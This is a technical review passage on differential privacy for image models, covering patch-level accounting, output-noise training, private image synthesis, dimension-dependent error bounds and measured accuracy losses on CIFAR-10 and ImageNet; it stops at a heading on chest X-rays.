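In *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping* (2026), Durmaz, Schuchardt and colleagues again consider a trusted party who trains with DP-SGD. They change only the privacy accounting, not the images or the training algorithm. Two datasets count as neighbours if they differ only inside one rectangle of a preset size in one image, which might contain a face or a number plate.

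Many training programs show the network a random crop of each image, and a crop that misses the rectangle reveals nothing about it. The sampling rate q can therefore be multiplied by the probability that a crop touches the rectangle. Take an image of 1,000×1,000 pixels, a crop of 100×100 and a central rectangle of 10×10. Along each side, the crop has 901 possible starting positions, and 109 of them touch the rectangle. The probability is

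$$\left(\frac{109}{901}\right)^2\approx 1.5\%,$$

so a sampling rate of 1% falls to 0.015% for that rectangle. With crops of 450×450, the probability is 69% and most of the benefit disappears.

Durmaz and colleagues tested the idea on segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, accounting for a 10×10 patch allowed less noise at the same ε. The usual accuracy score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, rose on average by over 40% for one network and over 110% for another, in relative terms. The privacy guarantee is weaker, however, because a face larger than 10×10 pixels or a person who appears in several images has less protection than ε implies. Durmaz and colleagues also set δ to 1/n, far above the usual recommendation.

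The method suits large images with small private regions. Durmaz and colleagues advise against it for CIFAR-10, where small crops would destroy the content. They also found that adding Gaussian noise to the pixels gave weaker privacy than the method, even with a standard deviation of 1,000 on a scale of 0 to 255. A 10×10 colour patch can change by a distance of up to 255 × √300 ≈ 4,417, so noise of 1,000 gives a noise multiplier of only 0.23.

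The table converts each guarantee into one for a whole image. The first three bounds come from adding up ε over pixels or coordinates, so they are upper limits on what an attacker could learn.

| Method | What ε covers | Example setting | Bound on ε for a whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelization, equal blocks | Any 16 pixels | 768×576 greyscale image, ε = 0.5 | 13,824 |
| Noise after PCA | One coordinate | 20 coordinates, ε = 1 | 20, if the directions and ranges were public |
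| LDP-Slicing | One processed pixel | 112×112 face, ε = 20 | 250,880 |
| Patch-level accounting | One 10×10 patch | Cityscapes, ε ≈ 5 | The ordinary ε of the same DP-SGD run |

### Noise on class scores

A classifier's output has far fewer coordinates than its input or its weights; for CIFAR-10, it is ten probabilities, one per class. In *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) add randomness to the output during training. They assume that the labels are public and only the images need protection, as when a patient's diagnosis is in a public registry but the scan is not.

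At each step, the network computes the class probabilities p for every image in the batch. The algorithm then draws a random set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters rp + α. A larger r makes the draw follow p more closely, and a larger α pulls it towards equal probabilities. The algorithm computes the loss from the random probabilities and the true label, then updates the weights by ordinary backpropagation, without clipping the gradients or adding noise to them.

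Rao and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4, compared with 92.35% without the added randomness. If the privacy guarantee held, the number of weights would no longer matter, which would nearly remove the problem of dimension for anyone willing to publish the labels.

The proof bounds how much the random probabilities reveal about an image. It then treats the gradient as post-processing, on the grounds that backpropagation uses only these probabilities. But backpropagation also uses the image. In a linear classifier, the score of class j is z_j = w_j · x, where x is the image and w_j holds the weights for that class. The gradient for those weights is

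$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w_j}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_j}\,x .$$

The randomness affects only the number that multiplies the image x. If an image is alone in its batch, the update to each class's weights is a scaled copy of that image, and anyone who compares the weights before and after the step can see the image. Larger batches and deeper networks mix the images in more complicated ways, but the gradient still depends on the raw pixels. Post-processing preserves the privacy guarantee only if it doesn't use the data again, and computing the gradient does, so the proof does not cover the released weights.

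In the same paper, Rao and colleagues prove that, for a single image, the average gradient with respect to the scores is the non-private gradient multiplied by a positive factor. They use this result to choose learning rates, but it also means the update carries information from the original image.

The proof has a second gap because the networks used batch normalization, which rescales each image's internal values using averages over the whole batch. One image can therefore change the probabilities of all the others, while the proof accounts only for the change in that image's own probabilities. Replacing batch normalization would fix this, but the path through the gradient would remain. Clipping the gradients and adding noise to them would close that path but bring back the dependence on the number of weights. Until someone proves that the weights are private, the 82.96% is not a private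 accuracy at ε = 1 and should not be ranked with DP-SGD results.

### Why synthetic images are hard

The hospital might prefer to share artificial scans that resemble the real ones. If it trains an image generator with differential privacy, it can produce any number of scans, and others can train any model on them, without further privacy loss. Gong (2026) notes in *Towards High Quality DP Image Synthesis* that this approach has worked reasonably well for data with few dimensions, but that clipping and noise can make generated images much less faithful and less useful.

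A generator has much more to learn than a classifier because it has to produce thousands of pixel values that fit together, while a ten-class classifier produces only ten scores. A larger output doesn't by itself mean more noise under DP-SGD, but image generators tend to have very many weights, and the total noise grows with the number of weights. In *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling*, Bayrooti, Esteves and colleagues (2026) trained about 350 million weights with batches of 1,024 images. The formula σC√d/B puts the noise in one step at about 18σ times the length of the longest possible averaged gradient.

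DP-Wavelet, a method from Bayrooti and colleagues, uses the privacy budget only on low-resolution content. A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse version and several layers of finer detail. The researchers start with a public model that generates images from captions, coarse content first. They fine-tune it privately to produce 32×32 coarse versions, and the original public model then fills in the detail. This second stage never uses the private images, so it is post-processing. They treat the captions as public.

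The idea depends on two hypotheses. The first is that coarse content holds most of what is specific to the private images, which would give a stronger gradient for the same noise. The second is that fine detail is similar in all images, which seems plausible for skin and hair in photographs but riskier for medical scans, where a small detail can decide the diagnosis. Privacy would not suffer, but the fine detail in the synthetic scans would come from whatever public images the model was trained on.

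Bayrooti and colleagues compared DP-Wavelet with DP-LDM, which privately fine-tunes parts of the public image generator Stable Diffusion. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the generated images as a group differ from real ones, so lower is better.

| | Faces, DP-Wavelet | Faces, DP-LDM | Everyday scenes, DP-Wavelet | Everyday scenes, DP-LDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
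| Public model, no fine-tuning | 54.5 | 64.7 | 23.1 | 13.2 |
| ε = 1 | 39.4 | 25.9 | 20.1 | 12.8 |
| ε = 10 | 22.2 | 22.9 | 19.4 | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 18.2 | 25.7 | 15.5 | 12.2 |

DP-Wavelet was slightly better than DP-LDM on faces at ε = 10, but clearly worse at ε = 1, where reducing noise should matter most. On a second measure, the visual difference between a generated image and the real image with the same caption, DP-Wavelet beat DP-LDM on both datasets at both values of ε, though by very little on everyday scenes.

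These results don't settle the case for coarse content, because the two methods start from different public models. Stable Diffusion probably led on everyday scenes before any private training because its training data covered them well. DP-Wavelet also trained slightly more weights than DP-LDM (350 million against 343 million), so any advantage would have to come from a stronger gradient rather than a smaller noise vector. A fairer test would fine-tune the same public model once on the coarse content and once on the full images.

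### Smaller synthetic datasets and how to score them

Producing more images doesn't make up for a poor generator. In *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation*, Zheng, Dasu and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work that generated 20 times as many images as the original dataset contained, but training on them still worked less well than training on the originals. Their own method instead produces a very small synthetic set designed for training classifiers.

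Zheng and colleagues' method passes private images through networks with random weights, averages the clipped outputs for each class, and adds noise. It then adjusts the synthetic images until they produce similar averages. Earlier methods computed a new noisy average from the private images at every adjustment. This method collects a fixed number of noisy averages first and reuses them as often as needed, without any further privacy loss.

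They also reduce the dimension before adding noise. If the averages have D coordinates but the useful information lies in d directions, projecting onto those directions reduces the squared length of the noise by a factor of D/d, because the clipping threshold stays the same. Projection discards any information outside those directions, so it helps only if this loss is smaller than the reduction in noise. They find the directions from auxiliary images made by a generative model, which avoids the leak in the PCA method above. With 50 synthetic images per class, they report a 10.0% improvement on CIFAR-10 over earlier private methods of this kind.

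These methods are hard to compare because they differ in their public data, their models and how they choose the final version. Gong developed DPImageBench to compare twelve of them under common conditions, on nine datasets and with seven measures of image quality and usefulness. It includes a private procedure for choosing a classifier trained on the synthetic images. Choosing the version that does best on the final test images makes the reported accuracy too high, and choosing it on private images without adding noise leaks information that ε doesn't count. Bayrooti and colleagues chose the number of training steps for DP-Wavelet by watching when the loss or the FID stopped improving, and their ε doesn't cover that choice either.

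## Whether theory allows the growth to be avoided

The length of the noise vector added in a DP-SGD step grows with the square root of d, the number of trained weights, but the error of the finished model does not have to grow with it. Noise raises the loss only in directions that the loss depends on. For the hardest possible data, the loss depends on every direction, and theorists have proved that the error must grow as √d. They have also proved error bounds that do not contain d for data with more structure.

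### The worst case for convex losses

Most of this theory concerns convex losses, whose graph is a single bowl. The usual classification loss is convex for a linear probe but not for a network with trained hidden layers. The theory also assumes that no example's gradient is longer than some constant G (a "Lipschitz" loss) and that the weights stay within a region of diameter D. The excess error is the average training loss at the private weights minus the lowest average loss in the region.

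Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) proved in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* that a noisy form of SGD has an excess error of order GD√d/(nε) on every dataset of n examples, up to logarithmic factors, and that no private algorithm can guarantee less. *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015) raised the lower bound by a factor of √ln(1/δ), and later algorithms matched it. The worst-case error is therefore of order

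$$GD\cdot\frac{\sqrt{d\,\ln(1/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon}.$$

Apart from constants, this expression matches the earlier estimate for the ratio of accumulated noise to accumulated gradient. The table evaluates it for n = 50,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ignoring constants, in units of GD, the most that the loss can differ between two points in the region.

| Trained weights | Example of that size | Worst-case excess error |
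|---|---|---|
| 6,410 | Linear probe on 640 features | 0.005 |
| 30,730 | Linear classifier on 32×32 images | 0.012 |
| 1.5 million | Linear classifier on 224×224 images | 0.08 |
| 9 million | WRN-40-4 (not convex, for scale only) | 0.20 |
| 217 million | | 1 |

At 217 million weights the formula guarantees nothing, because every point in the region already has an excess error of at most 1. With δ = 0, the worst-case error grows as d/(nε), which reaches 1 at only 50,000 weights. If the loss also curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the error falls to roughly the square of the values in the table, but it still grows with d.

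### How an accurate answer exposes its data

The lower bound comes from the problem of estimating an average. Bassily and colleagues considered records with d coordinates, each +1/√d or −1/√d, so each record x has length 1. They defined the loss of a weight vector θ as −θ·x. Among all θ of length at most 1, the one with the lowest average loss points in the direction of the average record. If a learner achieves a low loss, its output therefore points roughly in that direction, and rescaling it gives an approximate average.

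An observer can tell who contributed to an accurate average if it has enough coordinates. To check whether a person with record x contributed, the observer computes the inner product of x with the published average. The person's record adds x·x/n = 1/n to this product. If the signs are random, the other records shift it by only about 1/√(nd). With n = 50,000 and d = 9 million, the person's contribution is 13 times as large as this shift.

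A private average must therefore contain an error. An error of length s, spread evenly over all coordinates, shifts the product by about s/√d. The shift hides the person only if it is at least about 1/n, so s must be at least about √d/n. This is the lower bound for ε = 1, without the logarithm.

An algorithm cannot avoid the growth by distributing its errors unevenly. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) proved that at ε = 1, with δ well below 1/n, accurate averages of d coordinates require at least on the order of √d records. The proof uses fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers devised for watermarking digital content. These codes provide a way to generate records, together with a tracing procedure that identifies at least one person from any sufficiently accurate set of averages.

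A learner that violates differential privacy does not necessarily expose many people. But *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓ_p Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) proves that on some of the hardest convex problems, any learner that beats the best private error by more than a logarithmic factor exposes many of its training examples. If the learner uses no more data than it needs, an observer can identify a constant fraction of its training set.

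They also found that this does not extend to all learning. One counterexample is learning a cutoff on a line, where everything above the cutoff belongs to one class. No private algorithm can learn such rules in general, even though an ordinary algorithm that learns them exposes only a few examples. The weak average result of Knolle and colleagues' attack suggests that real scans may also be far from the worst case, although a stronger attack might expose more patients.

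### Which assumptions the lower bound needs

DP-SGD does not normally confine a network's weights to a bounded region, but for convex losses in general, the lower bound holds without that restriction. The original proof fails without the boundary because its loss, −θ·x, can then decrease without limit. Liu and Lu (2021) repaired the proof in *Lower Bounds for Differentially Private ERM* by extending the loss beyond the region so that it rises with distance from the boundary. If a private algorithm returns weights outside the region, moving them to the nearest point inside never increases the loss, and it preserves privacy because it is post-processing. An algorithm that beat the bound without a boundary could therefore beat it with one, which is impossible.

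The limit on gradient length gives no way to avoid the growth either, because DP-SGD imposes that limit by clipping. The lower bound still applies to any guarantee of low error on all losses, convex or not, because such a guarantee includes the convex ones. But the matching upper bound does not apply to deep networks, where even ordinary training has no general guarantee of finding the lowest loss.

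The assumption about the data is the easiest to question. In the hard datasets, all d coordinates matter about equally and each carries separate information about every record. Pixels in photographs depend strongly on one another, and the coordinates of a trained network's gradients probably do too.

### Data that vary in few directions

In a generalized linear model such as logistic regression, the loss depends on the weights θ only through the score θ·x. Each example's gradient is therefore a multiple of its feature vector x, so all gradients lie in the span of the training examples, a space whose dimension is the rank of the data. Noise perpendicular to that space doesn't change any training score, so it doesn't affect the training loss.

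Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*. The excess error is of order √rank/(nε), again up to logarithmic factors, and they showed that no private algorithm can do better in general. The rank is never more than n or d. For a two-class linear classifier on 500 scans of 224×224 colour pixels, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the worst-case formula gives 2.6, which guarantees nothing, while replacing d with a rank of 500 gives 0.15.

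Liu and Lu point out that the √d lower bound holds for generalized linear models when the weights are confined to a bounded region, even if the data have low rank. The boundary matters because noise pushes the weights a long way in directions that don't affect the scores. If the algorithm then has to shrink the weights to fit the region, it also shrinks the useful part.

Gradient clipping preserves the rank bound but changes the loss that the algorithm minimizes. Song and colleagues proved that for convex generalized linear models, the clipped algorithm minimizes a modified convex loss, and the bound holds for that loss. If the clipping threshold is far too low, the minimum of the modified loss can be far from the original minimum, no matter how much data there is.

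For images, the rank bound helps less than the example suggests. Real photographs contain slight variation in almost every direction, so the rank of a large dataset is close to the number of pixel values. With 50,000 scans instead of 500, the bound falls only from 0.026 to 0.015. For a linear probe on 640 features, it gives no improvement if the features have full rank. The result also concerns training loss, whereas the relevant rank for new images is that of the whole population they come from, which 500 scans cannot fully represent.

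### Gradients that are small in most directions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) relaxed the condition in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, so that gradients may point in every direction as long as they are short in most of them. For each k, choose the k directions that capture the gradients best, and let P_k be the projection onto them. A loss h is restricted Lipschitz continuous with coefficients G₀, G₁, …, G_d if

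$$\lVert (I-P_k)\nabla h(\theta)\rVert\le G_k\qquad\text{for every }\theta\text{ and every }k .$$

G₀ is the ordinary limit on gradient length, and G_k is the greatest length that can remain after removing k directions. For a generalized linear model whose data have rank r, G_r is zero.

Their theorem covers convex losses without a boundary, where D is now the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. If G_k ≤ G₀k^(−c) for some c > 1/2, then for any k the excess error of DP-SGD is at most of order

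$$G_0D\left(\frac{\sqrt{k\,\ln(1/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon}+k^{-c}\right).$$

The first term is the cost of noise in k directions, and the second is the cost of treating the rest as unimportant. The best choice of k gives

$$G_0D\left(\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon}\right)^{2c/(1+2c)} .$$

Ignoring constants, with n = 50,000, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the best k is about 600 and the new bound is about 0.002. The worst-case formula gives 0.2 for 9 million weights, while the new bound would stay at 0.002 even for 9 billion. If c were slightly above 1/2, the new bound would be about 0.008.

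DP-SGD does not require identifying the 600 directions, and it still adds noise to every coordinate. This noise causes a total drift that grows as √d, which the proof has to account for. The proof divides the remaining directions into groups, each about twice as large as the last. The drift is limited in the small groups, and in the large groups the gradient is too small for the drift to matter much.

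The training run in the theorem is far from practical. It uses one example per step and takes on the order of n² + d log²d steps, or several billion for 9 million weights. By comparison, De and colleagues processed about 10 million examples in their WRN-16-4 run on CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues also tested the idea on a simple convex problem, finding a central point for 10,000 records at ε = 2. The error grew with the dimension when every coordinate had the same weight in the loss, but stayed nearly constant when the weights decreased across coordinates. In the tests with decreasing weights, G_k fell only as k^(−1/4) or k^(−1/2), more slowly than the theorem requires, so the condition c > 1/2 may be stricter than necessary.

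### Curvature instead of the number of weights

A similar argument works for a single training step, even if the loss is not convex. The earlier bound assumed that the loss could curve equally strongly in every direction. A second-order expansion uses the actual curvature, which the matrix H of second derivatives describes. If the averaged gradient is g and the noise is z/B, then

$$\mathbb E\!\left[L\!\left(\theta-\eta\Big(g+\frac zB\Big)\right)\right]\approx L(\theta)-\eta\lVert g\rVert^2+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(g^{\top}Hg+\frac{\sigma^2C^2}{B^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)\right).$$

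The expected value of zᵀHz is σ²C² times the sum of the diagonal entries of H, because different coordinates of the noise are independent and their products average to zero. This sum is the trace, tr(H), and it equals the total curvature over any complete set of perpendicular directions. A flat direction adds nothing to the trace, however much noise it receives. Dividing the trace by the largest curvature gives one measure of effective dimension.

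*Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) derives such an expansion with an added term for random differences between batches, and calculates the progress per processed example at the best learning rate. With σ fixed, larger batches reduce the damage from noise but waste more examples on each step, so progress per example is greatest at an intermediate batch size.

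The table applies the expansion to the earlier step with 9 million weights, σ = 3, C = 1, B = 4,096 and a gradient of length 0.3. The curvatures are invented. The curvature is 1 along each of 1,000 directions, whose span contains the gradient, and takes a smaller value along all the others. The last column gives the expected progress as a share of progress without noise.

| Curvature in the other directions | Effective dimension | Share of progress kept |
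|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000,000 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 91,000 | 65% |
| 0.0001 | 1,900 | 99% |

All three networks have the same number of weights and the same noise. The middle row also shows that nearly flat directions can noticeably hurt performance if there are millions of them.

For a deep network, this explains the effect of one small step but does not guarantee the result of training. The curvature changes as the weights move, and noise from thousands of steps can move them to where the expansion no longer holds. The loss also curves downwards in some directions, which subtract from the trace, so the trace can be small even where the loss is not flat.

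For convex losses, Ma, Marinov and Zhang (2022) obtained a guarantee for the whole run in *Dimension Independent Generalization of DP-SGD for Overparameterized Smooth Convex Optimization*. In their bound for new data, the part due to privacy is of order

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{\varepsilon^2 n},$$

where H now has to bound the curvature at all possible weights. In logistic regression on feature vectors of length at most 1, the trace is at most 1/4 for any number of features. With n = 50,000, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and all other constants set to 1, the privacy term is about 0.00006, compared with about 0.004 for ordinary sampling error. Their proof does not work in a bounded region, and no such limit on the trace is available for a deep network.

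Input dimension can still affect the error through the length of the best weights, which these bounds treat as a constant. A 32×32 colour image with values between 0 and 1 can have length 55, so the hospital would have to shrink such images to length 1. If the larger image only repeats information, weights of the same length can use the extra pixels to produce the same scores. If the extra pixels are irrelevant to the diagnosis, shrinking the image also shrinks the useful part, so the weights must be longer to produce the same scores.

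### What measured gradients look like

To test whether real gradients are concentrated in this way, Li and colleagues fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative at ε = 8. They trained about 7 million weights in its attention layers, and the model reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy. Over 2,000 steps, they recorded the average clipped gradient before adding noise, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these gradients were largest.

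The size of the kth component (its singular value) fell roughly as k^(−0.6) over the first 1,000 directions. Li and colleagues then repeated the private training but kept only the part of each gradient in the top 100 directions, while still adding noise to all 7 million coordinates. Accuracy was as high as before, so 100 directions contained enough information to learn the task.

However, this decay is too slow to confirm the theorem's condition. If the singular values fall as k^(−0.6), the length left after removing k directions falls only as about k^(−0.1), but the theorem requires a decay faster than k^(−0.5). If the trend continues across all 2,000 recorded gradients, about 20% of their total squared length lies outside the top 100 directions. This is 45% of a typical gradient's length, compared with at most 1% if c = 1. The retraining experiment is therefore better evidence for a low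 effective dimension than the spectrum is. Li and colleagues say that their measurements do not fully validate the condition.

They found similar spectra when they fine-tuned RoBERTa models with 14 million and 50 million trained weights, and DistilGPT-2, which generates text, with 10.6 million. The retraining result was less robust. In the successful runs, the model chose a word to complete a sentence about the review, a task similar to its pretraining. When the researchers instead added a randomly initialized output layer, training in the top 100 directions reached about 90% on some runs and about 50% on others, no better than guessing. They suspect the random layer was responsible.

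This matters for images because a network trained from scratch starts with random weights in every layer. Li and colleagues did not measure image models, but they cite earlier work in which the gradients of convolutional image classifiers settled into a small and fairly stable set of directions during ordinary training. That work makes a low effective dimension plausible for images too, but it does not show that gradients also settle this way under clipping and noise, or that they do so early enough in training to help.

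### Exact results for regression

Bounds that ignore constants are of little use when the number of weights d is close to the number of examples n, because an error of order d/n could then mean a good model or a useless one. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025) calculated exact errors for this case in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*. They let d and n grow together, with the ratio γ = d/n fixed, and assumed features that vary equally in all directions.

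One of the algorithms they studied adds a random linear term to the loss before minimizing it. Let s² be the variance of the noise already in the labels and ν the strength of the random term. When they let the other penalties in the loss approach zero, the squared error on new data approaches

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,s^2+\frac{\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,\nu^2\qquad(\gamma<1),$$

where the second part is the cost of the added randomness. The table uses s = ν = 0.2, on a scale where predicting zero for everything gives an error of about 1.

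| Weights per example, γ | Error without added randomness | Extra error from added randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 32 |

When a model has more weights than training examples, the extra error becomes infinite, while the training error stays finite. The training examples don't vary in some directions, so the training loss doesn't constrain the weights there, and the random term moves them further and further away. By the argument for generalized linear models, noise in those directions doesn't increase the training loss, but a new example can vary in them. The error is infinite only in the limit; a penalty on large weights would keep it finite, and the privacy guarantee itself requires some penalty.

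For gradient descent with clipping and noise, Bombari, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the best possible rate in *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates*. If the features vary about equally in all directions, the error is of order

$$\gamma+\frac{\gamma^2}{\rho^2},$$

where ρ is another measure of the privacy budget, and smaller again means stronger. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ρ = 1 corresponds to an ε of about 5 and ρ = 0.1 to about 0.5. Linear regression on the 3,072 values of 50,000 small images has γ = 0.061. The privacy term is then only 6% of the first term at ρ = 1, but about six times as large as the first term at ρ = 0.1, ignoring constants.

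Earlier analyses set the clipping threshold so high that almost no gradient reached it, which required extra noise. Bombari and colleagues proved that a threshold below the typical gradient length works better in this model if the learning rate is chosen to suit it. They also studied features whose variation falls off as a power law, which probably resemble real images more closely. For these features, the error is a power of γ with an exponent that depends on ρ.

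In linear regression, the number of weights equals the input dimension, so these results cannot separate the two. Bombari and Mondelli (2024) separated them in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*. They analysed a two-layer network that keeps its random first layer fixed and trains only the second, so the second layer can have any number of weights. With m for the input dimension, privacy increases the error on new data by at most the order of

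$$\frac{m}{n\varepsilon}+\sqrt{\frac mn}+\sqrt{\frac{n}{m^{3/2}}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The number of trained weights does not appear. Beyond a minimum of order n², the network can be as wide as one likes.

Their explanation is that the model needs only about m examples to learn what it can, and the extra examples make up for the accuracy lost to privacy. The theorem therefore requires n to be much larger than m, but also much smaller than m^(3/2). In this range the non-private model has stopped improving, and it would improve again only as n approached m². It is unknown whether private training could match that improvement.

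For CIFAR-10, m = 3,072 and m^(3/2) is about 170,000, so 50,000 images fall within the range. But at ε = 1 the three terms are 0.06, 0.25 and 0.54. Their sum is close to the error of a model that always outputs zero, so "for free" describes a limit that CIFAR-10 is too small to reach. The minimum width would also be on the order of 2.5 billion weights. The bound no longer depends on the number of weights, but it still depends on the input dimension m. For 224×224 images, m exceeds 50,000 and the theorem does not apply.

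Bombari and Mondelli also trained ordinary two-layer networks privately on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Accuracy rose until the network had about 100,000 weights, then stayed level up to about 10 million. This supports the idea that extra weights can be harmless, but it isn't evidence for the theorem. MNIST images have m = 784 pixels, and the 50,000 training images exceed the theorem's limit of m^(3/2) ≈ 22,000.

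### A limit that does not depend on dimension

Even with a low effective dimension, DP-SGD needs a minimum amount of noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) derived one such limit in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*. They considered a single pass through shuffled data in M batches, with an attacker who sees every noisy update. Either the noise multiplier satisfies

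$$\sigma\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}},$$

or the attacker can do clearly better than guessing. The same limit holds, up to a constant factor, when each example enters a batch independently.

With 50,000 images and batches of 4,096, there are M = 12 batches and the threshold is 0.45. Below it, the attacker can reduce the rates of both false alarms and misses to about 29%, compared with 50% from guessing, and ε must be at least 0.87. The threshold falls only slowly as the number of batches grows, and is still 0.19 with a million batches.

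Ertan and van Dijk report that noise at this level already reduces accuracy substantially in their experiments. The threshold is the same for a small linear probe and a network with 9 million weights. It also matters little for the image classifiers of De and colleagues, which used a σ of 3, far above the threshold.

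## How much accuracy image classifiers lose

No theorem predicts the accuracy of a deep network trained with DP-SGD, so the amount of accuracy lost has to be measured in experiments. The usual measure is the gap in test accuracy between a private network and a similar one trained on the same images without privacy. This gap depends on both networks, so it can be small because both are inaccurate.

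### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Abadi and colleagues published early results for DP-SGD in 2016. Trained on MNIST's 60,000 training digits, a network with one hidden layer reached 97% accuracy at ε = 8 and 90% at ε = 0.5, compared with 98.3% without privacy. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 73% at ε = 8, compared with about 80% without privacy. Its convolutional layers were pretrained on CIFAR-100, which they treated as public data, and DP-SGD trained only the later layers.

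By 2022, networks trained from scratch had beaten that result. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 training images and δ = 10⁻⁵. The first row is from Tramèr and Boneh (2021), who extracted features from each image with a ScatterNet, a set of fixed mathematical filters, and trained only a small classifier on them. The Wide ResNet rows are from De and colleagues.

| Network | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
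|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterNet and small classifier | 60.3% | 67.2% | 69.3% | – | – | 71% |
| WRN-16-4 (2.75 million weights) | 56.8% | 64.9% | 69.2% | 71.9% | 79.5% | over 94% |
| WRN-40-4 (8.9 million weights) | 56.4% | 65.9% | 70.7% | 73.5% | 81.4% | over 95% |

WRN-40-4 loses about 39 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 8. Even at ε = 8, it misclassifies nearly four times as many images as the non-private version. The two versions differ slightly because the non-private one uses batch normalization, which mixes information between the images in a batch and is therefore incompatible with DP-SGD.

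Each doubling of ε raises the accuracy of WRN-40-4 by 7 to 10 points. By the earlier estimate, doubling the number of images should help against the noise as much as doubling ε. If that holds here, a hospital would need roughly 400,000 images at ε = 1 to match the accuracy it would get with 50,000 at ε = 8. This is only a rough guide, since extra images also help in ordinary training.

The gap between a model's accuracy with and without privacy can be a misleading way to compare models. At ε = 3, the ScatterNet loses less than 2 points and WRN-40-4 loses about 24, but WRN-40-4 is still more accurate. The ScatterNet loses so little because its fixed features limit it to 71% even without privacy. At ε = 1 and 2, however, the ScatterNet is more accurate, and De and colleagues think this is because it needs few training steps.

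Private networks misclassify many of even the images they were trained on. In a trial run at ε = 8, De and colleagues' WRN-40-4 correctly classified 81.5% of its training images and 79.7% of held-out images. Ordinary networks of this size can fit almost all of their training images. The private network therefore loses accuracy mostly through underfitting rather than overfitting, which makes sense if noise slows learning and the privacy budget limits the number of training steps.

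Some later results are higher. Klause and colleagues combined De and colleagues' training methods with their own way of rescaling signals inside the network, and reached 82.5% accuracy at ε = 8. Tang and colleagues (2023) beat both the ScatterNet and De and colleagues' networks by starting from features learned on images generated by a random process. Mokhtari and colleagues describe Tang and colleagues' result as the best on CIFAR-10 without public data.

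Rao and colleagues report still higher accuracy, up to 88.61% at ε = 8, but their proof does not cover the released weights. They also quote 79.0% at ε = 4.46 from Monir and Ghinita (2024), whose method adds noise inside the network. Both methods aim to protect only the images, so even with a sound proof, their guarantee would be weaker than DP-SGD's. Privacy proofs are easy to get wrong, and Mokhtari and colleagues have set up a public leaderboard that lists each new result as unverified until someone reproduces it and checks the proof.

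The ε values in the table also exclude the privacy loss from tuning. De and colleagues chose the learning rate and the noise multiplier by comparing many trial runs on CIFAR-10 itself.

### ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1%. In 2022, Kurakin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on it privately from scratch and reached 6.9% at ε = 13.2. De and colleagues then reached 32.4% at ε = 8 and δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, using 1.27 million training images and NF-ResNet-50, a version of ResNet-50 without batch normalization. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 55.8% of the test images.

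*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) reports 77% accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained without privacy. NF-ResNet-50 is about as accurate when trained without privacy, so private training lowered its accuracy by roughly 45 points.

Part of this loss may come from too little tuning. The run took about 72,000 steps with 16,384 images each, or more than 900 passes through the data, so De and colleagues could do only a few trials with a single random seed. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2023) later reached 39.2% at the same ε with extensive tuning and several kinds of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

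Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers (2025), in *DP-MicroAdam*, came close to this with 38.1%, using a private training method that updates only about 1% of the weights at each step. In November 2025 they still gave 39.2% as the best result. Their network, WRN-16-4, has about 3 million weights with an output layer for 1,000 classes, compared with roughly 25 million in NF-ResNet-50. Both runs used the same noise multiplier, the same batch size and almost the same number of steps, so the noise vector added at each step was about a third as long for the smaller network.

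The gain of nearly 6 points on ImageNet may come from the smaller network, but the optimizer and the data augmentation changed as well. Hudişteanu and colleagues compared their optimizer with DP-SGD on the same network on CIFAR-10, and the two differed by less than 2 points at every ε from 2 to 8. The optimizer alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the ImageNet gain, although it might matter more there.

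The smaller network's accuracy loss is hard to estimate because Hudişteanu and colleagues report neither its non-private accuracy on ImageNet nor the image size. De and colleagues trained the larger WRN-40-4 without privacy on ImageNet images reduced to 32×32 pixels, and it reached 57.4% accuracy. If the private WRN-16-4 was also trained on images that small, it probably lost less than 20 points. With larger images, the non-private accuracy and the loss could both be higher.

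### Chest X-rays and retinal photographs

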